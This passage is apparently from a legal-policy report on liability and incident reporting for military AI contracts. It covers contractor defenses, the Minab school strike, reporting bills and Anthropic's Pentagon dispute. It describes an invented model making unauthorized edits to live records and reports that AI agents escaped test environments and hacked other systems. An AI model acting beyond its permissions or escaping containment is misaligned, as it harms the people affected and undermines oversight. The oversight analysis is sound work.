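Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that Boyle protects a contractor only when it is sued for something the government directed it to do. The military had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told the company to leave them unsupervised. Justice Alito, dissenting, feared that trials would expose sensitive documents, force commanders to testify and ask juries to judge wartime decisions. Hencely still has to prove his case before Fluor can be held liable.

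Since the Supreme Court's decision, working in a war zone no longer protects contractors from state tort suits by itself. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) says a "conduct-specific inquiry" has replaced a categorical rule. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes that the decision also overrides similar rules in other appeals courts, including the influential one in Washington, D.C. Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* interprets it as weakening defenses that contractors had long relied on. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that suppliers will rethink their prices.

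None of this commentary is mainly about AI, but its distinction between an order and a permission matters for AI contracts. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose but does not direct the developer to build it in any particular way, so it would give the developer little help under either Boyle or Yearsley. Google's reported promise to adjust its safety settings on request could lead to an order. If the Pentagon asked Google in writing to switch off a particular filter, and someone suffered harm that the filter would have prevented, Google could argue that it had done exactly what the government told it to do. That argument would be harder to make if the change had also made the model less accurate and the Pentagon had not asked for that.

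The ruling could also affect the engineers OpenAI has agreed to place with combatant commands. An engineer who changes a model's instructions on an officer's order is probably as well protected as the dike builders were. One who connects the model to a database the command had put off limits seems closer to Fluor's position. A careful company will now want the government's instructions in writing, which would also create the kind of record that the public agreements lack.

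### The invented example under Boyle

Boyle doesn't apply to the agency's $3 million loss, because that is a dispute between the parties to a contract. Their agreement has no terms on compensation or unauthorized edits, so the agency would struggle to identify a promise the developer had broken. An ordinary contract might not have helped either, because a standard clause long used in federal purchasing frees the supplier from paying for damage to government property if a defect causes the damage after the government has accepted the goods. The agency would probably bear the whole loss, and the developer would keep its $40 million.

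The traveler never signed anything, so he could try to sue the developer for negligence. To use the defense, the developer would have to meet all three conditions.

| Condition | Evidence in the example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved reasonably precise specifications | The agreement sets a target refusal rate but has no term on editing files | Not met |
| The model conformed to the specifications | The model hit the refusal target | Met, but it tells a court little about the edits |
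| The developer warned of dangers it knew of and the government did not | The program office received an appendix recording 3 unauthorized edits in 400 runs | Probably met, unless a court finds the appendix too obscure |

The developer would probably fail, because the agency specified a result and left the method to the developer, as in the air conditioner contract. The traveler is complaining about something the agreement did not mention.

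A request for fewer refusals could count as a precise specification, depending on how the agency wrote it and what harm followed. The disputed OpenAI text asked for "minimal refusal rates", which gives no number and is unlikely to be precise enough to support the defense, whatever the harm. A limit of, say, 2% on an agreed set of 5,000 requests is precise about the result but lets the developer choose which refusals to remove. The defense would be strongest if the agency had listed the refusals it wanted removed, such as refusals to translate captured weapons manuals. If a stranger then suffered harm because the model translated such a manual, the developer would have done what the agency asked for. Even a detailed list of refusals would not be a defense to a suit about rewritten records.

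A more troubling flaw is that the warning condition covers only dangers the supplier knew of. The justices considered a rival rule that would have required the contractor to warn of risks and tell the government about safer designs "reasonably known by it". They rejected it, partly because they did not want to put a contractor at risk "unless it identifies all design defects". A developer can therefore avoid having to report a fault, and possibly losing the sale, by never looking for one.

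The developer can influence how much it knows by choosing how many tests to run. If a model makes unauthorized edits in 0.75% of runs, a developer that runs it 400 times has about a 5% chance of seeing none. A developer that stops after 100 runs has about a 47% chance of seeing none, and if it sees none, it can truthfully say it knew of no such danger. The justices wrote the condition to stop companies from hiding what they know, and it does that reasonably well, but it does much less to make them find out more.

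Other parts of American law impose a broader duty to warn. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the asbestos case behind Sharkey's turbine comparison, the U.S. Supreme Court held that makers of ship's equipment had to warn of dangers they knew about or had *reason* to know about. The ruling concerned maritime law and did not change Boyle.

An agency can fix this without waiting for the courts by writing the tests into the specification. If the contract required 400 runs with every planned tool connected, a developer that ran 100 would not have conformed to the specification and would lose the defense. The risk forecasts in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements are a poor substitute because they mostly concern future models.

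The integrator might have a better defense than the developer. If the agency had approved the integrator's list of tools in writing, the government would have considered and accepted the write tool. In the example, the agency only received the list, which is probably not enough. But if it had also signed the list, the law could have protected the company that had the easiest precaution available.

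Even without the contractor defense, the traveler would have a hard time winning. He would have to learn that a model had altered his record, then get the logs to prove it. The government can refuse to release secret evidence, which sometimes ends the case. The developer could also argue that the integrator connected the tool, the agency approved the system and foreign police made the arrest.

### Civilian agencies and clients outside the United States

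Boyle was about military equipment, and courts disagree about whether the defense extends to civilian agencies. Brennan thought the majority's reasoning would cover anything made to order for the government, including mail trucks and elevators. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied the defense to an ambulance in 1993, but the one in San Francisco has limited it to military equipment. A developer that builds a benefits chatbot for a health department therefore cannot be sure of protection. The chatbot's users might have a better chance of suing the government than the traveler did, because the harm would happen inside the country and have nothing to do with combat. They would still have to show that the official who chose or configured the chatbot was careless in a way that did not involve policy judgment.

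The government contractor defense protects decisions by the US government, so an American developer would have little basis for using it over a model it built for another country. In the European Union, a new product liability directive that expressly covers software and AI applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but a ministry's wishes in a contract are not legal requirements. A developer that supplies a model to an integrator as a component can also escape liability if the defect comes from the design of the whole product. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a wrongful detention.

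British law leaves more room to sue the government itself. Soldiers' families sued the Ministry of Defence over lightly armored Land Rovers in Iraq, and in 2013 the UK Supreme Court let some of their equipment claims go ahead. The judges thought combat immunity should not automatically cover buying decisions made far from the battlefield. On that reasoning, a British ministry might have to defend its choice of an AI model in court, though judges would probably be cautious about second-guessing it.

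### When the government agrees to pay

The government often won't reimburse a contractor that has no legal defense, as Hercules and a smaller chemical company learned in 1996. Both had made Agent Orange, the herbicide American forces sprayed in Vietnam, under contracts that specified its formula. In 1984 they and other manufacturers settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. Hercules's share was almost $19 million, and the other company's was about $3 million.

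Both companies asked the government to reimburse them, but the Supreme Court refused by six votes to two in *Hercules v. United States*. The government had never promised in writing to cover claims by third parties, and the justices would not infer such a promise. They noted that the Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, which rules out most open-ended promises to pay. By settling, the companies also lost the chance to use the contractor defense. An appeals court used an early version of it to dismiss claims by veterans who had refused to settle.

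An AI company should therefore be wary of a program manager's assurance that the department will look after it. Some commercial software terms have the same problem because they make the customer cover the supplier's legal costs, which a federal agency generally cannot promise to do without authority from Congress.

Congress has provided ways for the government to take on the cost, and each comes with conditions.

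| Law | What it covers | What the contractor gets | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Law 85-804 (1958) | Risks that a defense-related contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear | The government pays claims that insurance does not, except where senior managers acted in bad faith | The right to sue, with the government's money behind the contractor |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Anti-terrorism products that the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed, after an act of terrorism | A cap on liability; the best-reviewed products also get a presumption that the contractor defense applies | Damages up to the cap, or nothing if the defense succeeds |
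| PREP Act (2005) | Vaccines, drugs and devices that the health secretary names in a declared emergency | Immunity, except for willful misconduct | A claim on a federal compensation fund |

Public Law 85-804 is the best fit for a military model. The Army used it in 1998 to indemnify the maker of its anthrax vaccine against claims over bad reactions. An AI developer would have to persuade a senior official that the model's risks were unusually hazardous, which is hard to reconcile with marketing the model as reliable. The contract would also have to define the risk in advance. "Unauthorized changes to live records" would be easy to define, but the most worrying failures of a new model are often ones nobody has thought of. The public parts of the AI agreements contain no indemnity of this kind.

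The SAFETY Act would not have helped in the invented example, because a model rewriting records on its own is not an act of terrorism. It could apply to a model that screens luggage. Its most useful feature for AI is that a company must give the government evidence that its product works and is safe to get the protection. Boyle's warning condition, by contrast, requires a company to disclose only the dangers it already knows about.

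The PREP Act is the most generous to companies, and Emergent BioSolutions is an example of what immunity leaves out and what must be in place to make it tolerable. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Emergent, a successor to the firm that made the Army's anthrax vaccine, $628 million, mostly to reserve space for making Covid-19 vaccines. In March 2021 the public learned that workers at its Baltimore plant had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors then found dirty conditions and poorly trained staff, and production stopped for months.

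Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that Emergent's poor quality control had wasted nearly 400 million doses. They also said employees had removed warning tags from containers before FDA officials visited. The government ended the contract in November 2021. The spoiled batch never reached the public, so no court had to rule on the company's immunity. Taxpayers lost much of what they had paid for. Emergent lost the contract's remaining value and later agreed to pay $40 million to settle a lawsuit by its shareholders.

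Emergent lost business despite its immunity, and the FDA still kept bad doses off the market. Developers of military AI with similar immunity would face no such regulator. The compensation fund also offers weak protection, having rejected most of the Covid-19 claims it has decided and paid only a few. If Congress gave AI companies immunity and copied the fund too, people harmed by a model could be left with a right to compensation that rarely leads to payment.

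### The school in Minab

No court has yet applied any of these rules to a frontier model. The harm people most often discuss in connection with such a model is the American strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. The missile struck at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iranian officials said it killed more than 175 children and teachers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a later figure of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

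The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to choose many of its targets in that campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

The strongest evidence so far concerns outdated intelligence. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have relied on old information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes satellite images showing new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who didn't compare old images with new ones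 would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had left a note that the site was a school, but the people choosing targets missed it.

Nearly everyone involved has denied responsibility or declined to comment:

- **The Pentagon** told Reuters in July that its investigation was still going on, and it had not released any findings by November 26. Hegseth had said in March only that the military was investigating and never targets civilians. Asked about the role of AI, his office referred reporters to Central Command, which declined to comment.
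- **President Trump** said on June 24, "I don't think it was us." An initial military inquiry had found months earlier that American forces were probably responsible.
- **Palantir** maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- **Anthropic's** chief executive said he did not know whether Claude had played a part. A source close to the company told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that American forces were using Claude extensively in the war but that it did not draw up lists of targets.
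- **The Defense Intelligence Agency**, which runs the target databases, did not directly address their reported flaws. A spokesperson pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, while Outlook India reports that the Pentagon's unreleased investigation found that old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed. Both accounts could be right. If a database wrongly listed the building as military, software that combined databases quickly would have passed the error on, and a person who trusted the software would have approved the strike. It is not publicly known whether Maven put the school forward or only displayed an older entry, whether Claude handled any of the data, or what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen.

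The military may be unable to answer some of these questions. In an earlier case involving AI and a civilian death, it told journalists it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a particular strike, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A family suing a software company has to prove that the software contributed to the death, which is nearly impossible if the military kept no record of using it.

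Hencely makes such a suit slightly more conceivable. The military itself decided to fire, and nothing in the ruling lets a court second-guess that decision. But a family could argue that Palantir should have built the system to flag a target that public maps showed as a school. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them. Under the air-conditioner example, the contractor's defense is weaker if the government did not specify a safety feature. Palantir's commercial incentives may also be changing, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that the company was now emphasizing civilian protection.

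The closest precedent is the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after the ship's Aegis combat system labeled the plane as a fighter jet. Families sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Hencely casts some doubt on that reasoning as it applied to the companies, though the court would probably still treat the order to fire as the Navy's own decision. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, and the builders of Aegis paid nothing.

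Legal scholars disagree mainly about where reform should start. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, asks whether a test from 1988 still suits the way contractors work now. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, thinks the main problem lies with the Pentagon, which had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm but eliminated their positions under Hegseth. She describes contractors as "indemnified from product liability". That overstates the law, especially since her article appeared the day after Hencely, but it is close to what happens in practice when the victims are foreign civilians.

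Crootof is mainly concerned with accidents. Criminal courts can punish a deliberate war crime, and a state may owe reparations if it breaks international law, but neither guarantees anything to a family whose child died in an honest mistake. She proposes a mechanism to compensate civilians whether or not anyone committed a crime, which would also give the military a financial reason to avoid mistakes. The obvious objection is that a government could come to treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, though families in Minab might still prefer that to the present arrangement.

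The United Nations regards the strike as a war crime, according to heise online's *UN* (2026). In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent another such strike. By late November nobody had publicly accepted responsibility for the deaths, and neither the Pentagon nor any company had announced compensation for the families.

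## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast

Nobody can compensate a victim or repair a model until someone reports what went wrong. On a classified network, the agency or the integrator usually sees a failure first, so the developer needs them to report it. Yet most American reporting rules require companies to inform the government but don't require the government to share what it knows.

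No federal program comprehensively tracks AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (Brown, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley. Any duty to report a contracted model's failure therefore has to come from cybersecurity rules, state law or the contract itself. GSA's clause, which requires notice within 72 hours, doesn't apply to the Pentagon's prototype agreements. The table lists the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026, with the drug-trial rule for comparison.

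| Rule | Status | Who reports | What counts | To whom | Deadline | Do Congress or the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012, the defense cyber clause | In force | Contractors and subcontractors | Mainly cyber incidents affecting sensitive defense data on their systems | Pentagon | 72 hours | No requirement |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception of the developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
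| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Large developers | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report by that office |
| 21 CFR 312.32 | In force, for drug trials only | Sponsor | Serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused | FDA and every investigator | 15 days; 7 days to FDA if fatal or life-threatening | Side effects usually appear in published results after the trial |
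| S. 4656, section 5 | Proposed | Contractors supplying designated frontier models | Theft, intrusion, tampering, vulnerabilities, concerning model behavior | Under secretary for research and engineering | 72 hours or 7 days | Armed services committees, within a further 7 days |
| Banks and Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Contractors with AI deals of $100 million or more | Theft of weights, vulnerabilities, concerning model behavior | Pentagon | 72 hours or 7 days | Unclear from press coverage |
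| House incident program for fiscal 2027 | Proposed; in the bill the House passed | Not specified | Harm, near misses, breaches of guardrails, degraded performance, exploitable weaknesses | Official chosen by the defense secretary | "Prompt" | Yearly report to Congress, 2027 to 2031 |

### The rules already on the books

The defense cyber clause comes from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the FAR. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must review its systems for evidence of what the intruder reached, report to the Pentagon within 72 hours and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. It must also give the Pentagon access to investigate on request. A subcontractor reports directly to the Pentagon and gives the report number to the company that hired it, so a main contractor cannot hide a supplier's incident from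 the Pentagon.

The clause is for ordinary contracts, but a separate regulation, 32 CFR part 236, requires the same reporting duty in every type of agreement under which a company holds such data, including other transactions. The 2025 prototype agreements therefore probably contain a 72-hour duty.

That duty is poorly suited to a misbehaving model. The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise or could harm a system or the information on it. Theft of a model tuned on the department's data could qualify. Theft of the general model it came from might not, if the developer kept the weights on a commercial system with no defense data. The clause doesn't require anyone to report a faulty model, such as one that misreads one photograph in ten. Separate security rules for contractors with clearances cover records on classified networks, and they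 also mainly concern intrusions and lost secrets.

California's law was written for AI, but it sets a high threshold for what must be reported. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. New York sets a shorter deadline but defines incidents similarly. Neither state requires the agency or the integrator to report.

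Drug trials handle this better because the duty to report begins with whoever is closest to the patient. A doctor must report a serious problem to the sponsor immediately, whether or not the doctor blames the drug. If the sponsor decides that the problem was unexpected and that there is a reasonable possibility the drug caused it, the sponsor has 15 days to warn FDA and every investigator giving the drug. It must also review earlier reports of similar reactions, which can connect unexplained cases at different hospitals. Notice can still come late, as it did at Rennes, but everyone involved knows who had to report to whom.

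### Three proposals in Congress

Section 5 of S. 4656, in the U.S. Senate's text, would put a reporting clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts. New contracts would need it from 30 days after the bill became law, and the department would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. The deadline would depend on the type of incident:

- **72 hours after discovery** for stolen model weights, foreign attempts to gain access, a compromised supply chain, and tampering with training data, system prompts, safety filters or monitoring. A model that tries to copy out its own weights counts as a theft.
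- **Seven days** for material vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior". The time starts when the contractor discovers a behavior that the department's guidance lists or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material.

Concerning behavior includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorized autonomous action, and materially increased ability in hacking, in chemical or biological weapons, or in automating AI research. This list is much better than California's because a contractor would have to report before anyone was hurt. A developer would also have to report such behavior in any model it had developed, even one the Pentagon did not use.

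The list is weaker on ordinary mistakes. If an update doubled the rate at which a model invented sources, the developer would have to decide whether this posed a "significant risk" to the department's operations, and might not know what those operations are. The defense secretary can add other types of incident, but the bill sets no deadline for reporting them.

Section 5 has two other gaps. It applies only to models that the secretary designates as having significant national security relevance, so a secretary who designated none would receive no reports. It also excludes concerning behavior that the developer has already disclosed to the department. This prevents duplicate paperwork, but a sentence deep in a test report could count as disclosure.

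The reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering. The defense secretary would pass them to the contracting officer, the AI office, Cyber Command and others, with no deadline. The list does not include the official who accepted the risk or the people using the model. The armed services committees would hear of an incident within seven days of the department receiving a report or discovering it itself. They could therefore learn of a theft up to ten days after the contractor discovered it, and of a concerning behavior up to 14 days after.

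Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, who also introduced S. 4656, proposed a narrower bill in October. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would keep the 72-hour and seven-day limits, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Companies would also have to report regularly on their security practices, including who has access to model weights, and on past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

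The certification is useful because it sets a date by which a company that has kept quiet about an incident will have made a false statement. The $100 million threshold is more doubtful. The 2025 prototype agreements have ceilings above it, but the Pentagon initially committed far less in at least three of them. Those agreements could fall below the threshold if the regulations counted money committed instead of the ceiling. The invented agency's $40 million contract would be exempt under either method.

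The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a May draft of a program modeled on existing safety reporting systems. Its definition of an incident is the broadest of the three and includes a model operating outside its approved guardrails and near misses, in which a model could foreseeably have caused significant harm but did not. An official would sort reports by whether they needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that any fixes in its corrective plan were in place before continuing to use the system. The program would also need a way to share logs and model information, which neither Senate bill provides for.

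But the draft doesn't specify who must report, and its only deadline is that reports be "prompt". By contrast, it gives the Pentagon's AI office a target of 30 days for putting newly released models on its platforms.

The promised protection for contractors may also be weak. Brown points out that the draft shields a person who reports in good faith from adverse contract action only "on the basis of that report alone". A company could still lose work over the fault that the report revealed. Pilots are better protected under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that the aviation regulator does not receive the reports directly. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. Brown also expects that broad reporting rules could make companies more reluctant to share unfinished models with the government. The government would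 then lose early access, when it can most easily ask for changes.

None of the three proposals appears to have reached a final bill by early December. The House program has come closest. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists it in the defense bill that the House passed on July 22, though lawmakers may have changed details since May. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk reports it as 219 to 206.

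The Senate's own version had stalled eight days earlier, on a vote of 50 to 46, when Democrats refused to begin debate. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) links their refusal to the Iran war, which is unrelated to AI reporting. House leaders also planned to attach a disputed voter identification bill, which Lee says lacked the votes to pass the Senate. The Banks and Gillibrand bill came more than two months after the House vote. All three proposals lapse in January if Congress does not act.

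### The altered records, day by day

The timeline shows what section 5 of S. 4656 would have added to the actual events of October if the section had already been law, the invented agency had belonged to the Pentagon, and the secretary had designated the model. It also shows when a drug sponsor would have had to act.

| Date | What happened in the example | What a rule would require | Who newly learns |
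|---|---|---|---|
| October 1 | The model rewrites 212 records | | Nobody |
| October 5 | Border police in an allied country hold a traveler | | The traveler and the police learn of the detention but not its cause |
| October 8 | An analyst notices an odd rating | | One analyst |
| October 9 | The integrator confirms the cause from its logs and tells the agency | Time starts under section 5 | The integrator and the agency |
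| October 12 | | The 72-hour limit passes, but it covers theft and tampering by intruders | Nobody |
| October 16 | | Integrator's seven-day report due, if it counts as a supplier of the model; Pentagon's notice to Congress due | The under secretary and the armed services committees |
| October 24 | | A drug sponsor would have to warn FDA and every investigator by now | Nobody, because no equivalent rule applies |
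| October 30 | The agency sends the developer a one-page summary | | The developer |
| November 6 | | Developer's own seven-day report due | Nobody new |

Under section 5, Congress would have learned of the incident two weeks before the developer did. The bill would require the developer to inform the Pentagon, but not the reverse. By November 6 the developer could report little that the agency did not already know. It could also argue that it did not need to report, since it had disclosed the three test edits in the appendix on May 15.

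Section 5 would have been more useful in the spring. If the developer first recognized the unauthorized edits as a problem on May 11, its report would have been due on May 18, 11 days before the agency's official signed the risk acceptance. But the secretary's office might not have forwarded the report to that official in time. A contract could require the developer to also send the report directly to whoever signs the risk acceptance.

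None of the American rules or proposals would require the agency to tell the allied police that it has corrected the false record they acted on, so they might stop the traveler again. Nor would anyone have to tell him that a model was involved. Other agencies may be running the same tuned model with similar tools, but they would find out about the incident only if the developer or the Pentagon decided to warn them.

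Secrecy explains some of this silence. The logs contain classified records, and the developer may have few people cleared to read them. Even the fact that the agency was rating these sources may be secret. An enemy who knew that a request to find duplicates could make the model rewrite files might try to get an analyst to make that request. A detailed public report could therefore do harm, so the agency has good reason not to publish its logs.

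But much of what the developer needs is not secret. The agency could have written on October 9 that a model with write access, asked to find duplicate records, had merged and rewritten 212 of them without permission. That would have let the developer try to reproduce the fault on dummy files the same day, without revealing a source or target. A contract could require an unclassified description within 72 hours and a classified annex, with the logs, as soon as a cleared engineer can receive it. OpenAI says it has cleared engineers in place for its Pentagon work, which should make the annex easier to deliver. The agency can provide neither document if it treats every fact about a classified system as classified.

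### When AI agents left their test environments

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. These failures happened while the companies were testing their own agents, not in a government deployment, but a client using agents from the same companies still had an obvious interest in knowing about them.

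Part of the government was dealing with the problem by early August. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret safety measures that the administration was working on with the companies, while lawmakers criticized its AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Companies were also pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming, which gave them a commercial reason to talk to officials. This does not establish that the Pentagon learned of the escapes before the public did, or that anyone warned the people using these companies' models on government networks. OpenAI's staff with security clearances were well placed to pass on such a warning, but no public account appears to show whether they did.

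The companies may have had little legal obligation to tell anyone in the United States. The defense cyber clause would apply only if an agent had affected defense data or a contractor's ability to provide critical support. California's law would apply only if someone had been hurt, a catastrophic risk had led to harm, or the model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. New York's law was not yet in effect.

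The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies have signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach linked to a model. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations. Some lawyers argue that testing before release counts as research and so falls outside the EU's AI Act.

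Section 5 of S. 4656 would have required any company with a designated model in Pentagon use to report the incident, because the section's list of reportable incidents includes "unauthorized autonomous action" and the duty covers every model the company develops. The company would have had seven days to report, or 72 hours if the agent had tried to reach model weights. The House program probably would not have applied, since it concerns AI systems within the Defense Department.

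If an agent breaks into another company's system, that company should be told before the government client, because it may still be exposed and most needs to know. A sensible order would be to tell the victim at once, then clients running related models, then the public once the victim has fixed the flaw. Clients need the warning before the story reaches the newspapers so that they have time to act, for example by cutting their agents' internet access for a week.

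### Checking whether reports arrive

If a contract requires incident reports and none arrive, the model may be working well, nobody may have looked for problems, or someone may have kept quiet. Defense cyber rules set reporting deadlines, but GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's records of cyber incidents were often incomplete and that the department could not always show it had notified the right leaders. AI incidents will be harder to record because they don't begin with an intruder or an alarm.

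A drill is the cheapest way to test a reporting chain. An agency could alter a dummy record the way a faulty model might, without warning the analysts, and time each step until the developer had enough information to reproduce the fault. In the invented example, it took eight days to confirm the cause and another 21 to tell the developer, who still had no logs. If 20 drills at several agencies each got the logs to an engineer with security clearance within three days, that would be good evidence that the contracts work, at least for faults that someone notices.

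To find faults that nobody notices, an outside auditor would have to read a random sample of the logs. Suppose an auditor read 1% of a year's tasks and found six unauthorized actions. The full year would probably contain about 600, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 1,300. If the companies and the agency had reported 30, they would have missed most incidents even if the true total were only 200. GAO or an inspector general could do the audit, since both already have staff with clearances.

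The House program's yearly reports would have to include the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, their categories and the main trends, but not how long anyone took to report or fix them. The reports would be more useful if they drew on four dates for each incident: when it happened, when someone noticed, when the developer heard and when a fix was in place. Those dates would show whether the delays were shrinking, and the Pentagon could publish the average delays without revealing any mission. The most persuasive evidence that reporting works would be a fault that one agency reported and the developer then fixed at a second agency before it did any damage there.

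## Whether a contract can hold a government to safety terms

A government's promise to share logs, or not to use a model for some purposes, does little for a developer if nobody can enforce it. The best evidence on enforcement comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although that dispute did not begin with a broken promise. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up two limits on use, Anthropic refused, and judges have since had to decide how far the government could go in response.

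### From two limits to a blacklist

The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out mostly uncontested facts. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, under looser rules than commercial customers. By January 2026 they could use it for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were banned throughout. The Pentagon knew about both bans when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

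In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary, traded emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

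Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the bans. The act lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later pointed out that the label treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the act treated it as essential.

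Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label on X and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off Claude that day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

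The cost to Anthropic far exceeded the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the label, and Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they stayed in place.

### What each side feared

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the approval role referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans.

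If Michael's account of the meeting is right, this is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But it is a reason to turn down the offer or change suppliers. It does not justify making a company that sells boots to the military stop using Claude in its accounts department.

The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company has no access to deployed models, so it stopped relying on the risk of a remote shutdown and turned to the risk that Anthropic would tamper with future versions. At a March hearing, the government's lawyer said the worry was that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the department was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. By August the government had conceded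 that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the question of whether the department could trust the company.

Government lawyers also argued that this danger existed whatever the department's contractual rights, because Anthropic could secretly alter a new model. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the label by accepting the Pentagon's terms. The argument also implies that written terms could not reassure the government, which is an odd position for a client that wants to settle safety by contract.

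The government's supporters see this as a question of democratic control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, said a company should not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic could reply that it had offered to leave.

### Two laws and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly, and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

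| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
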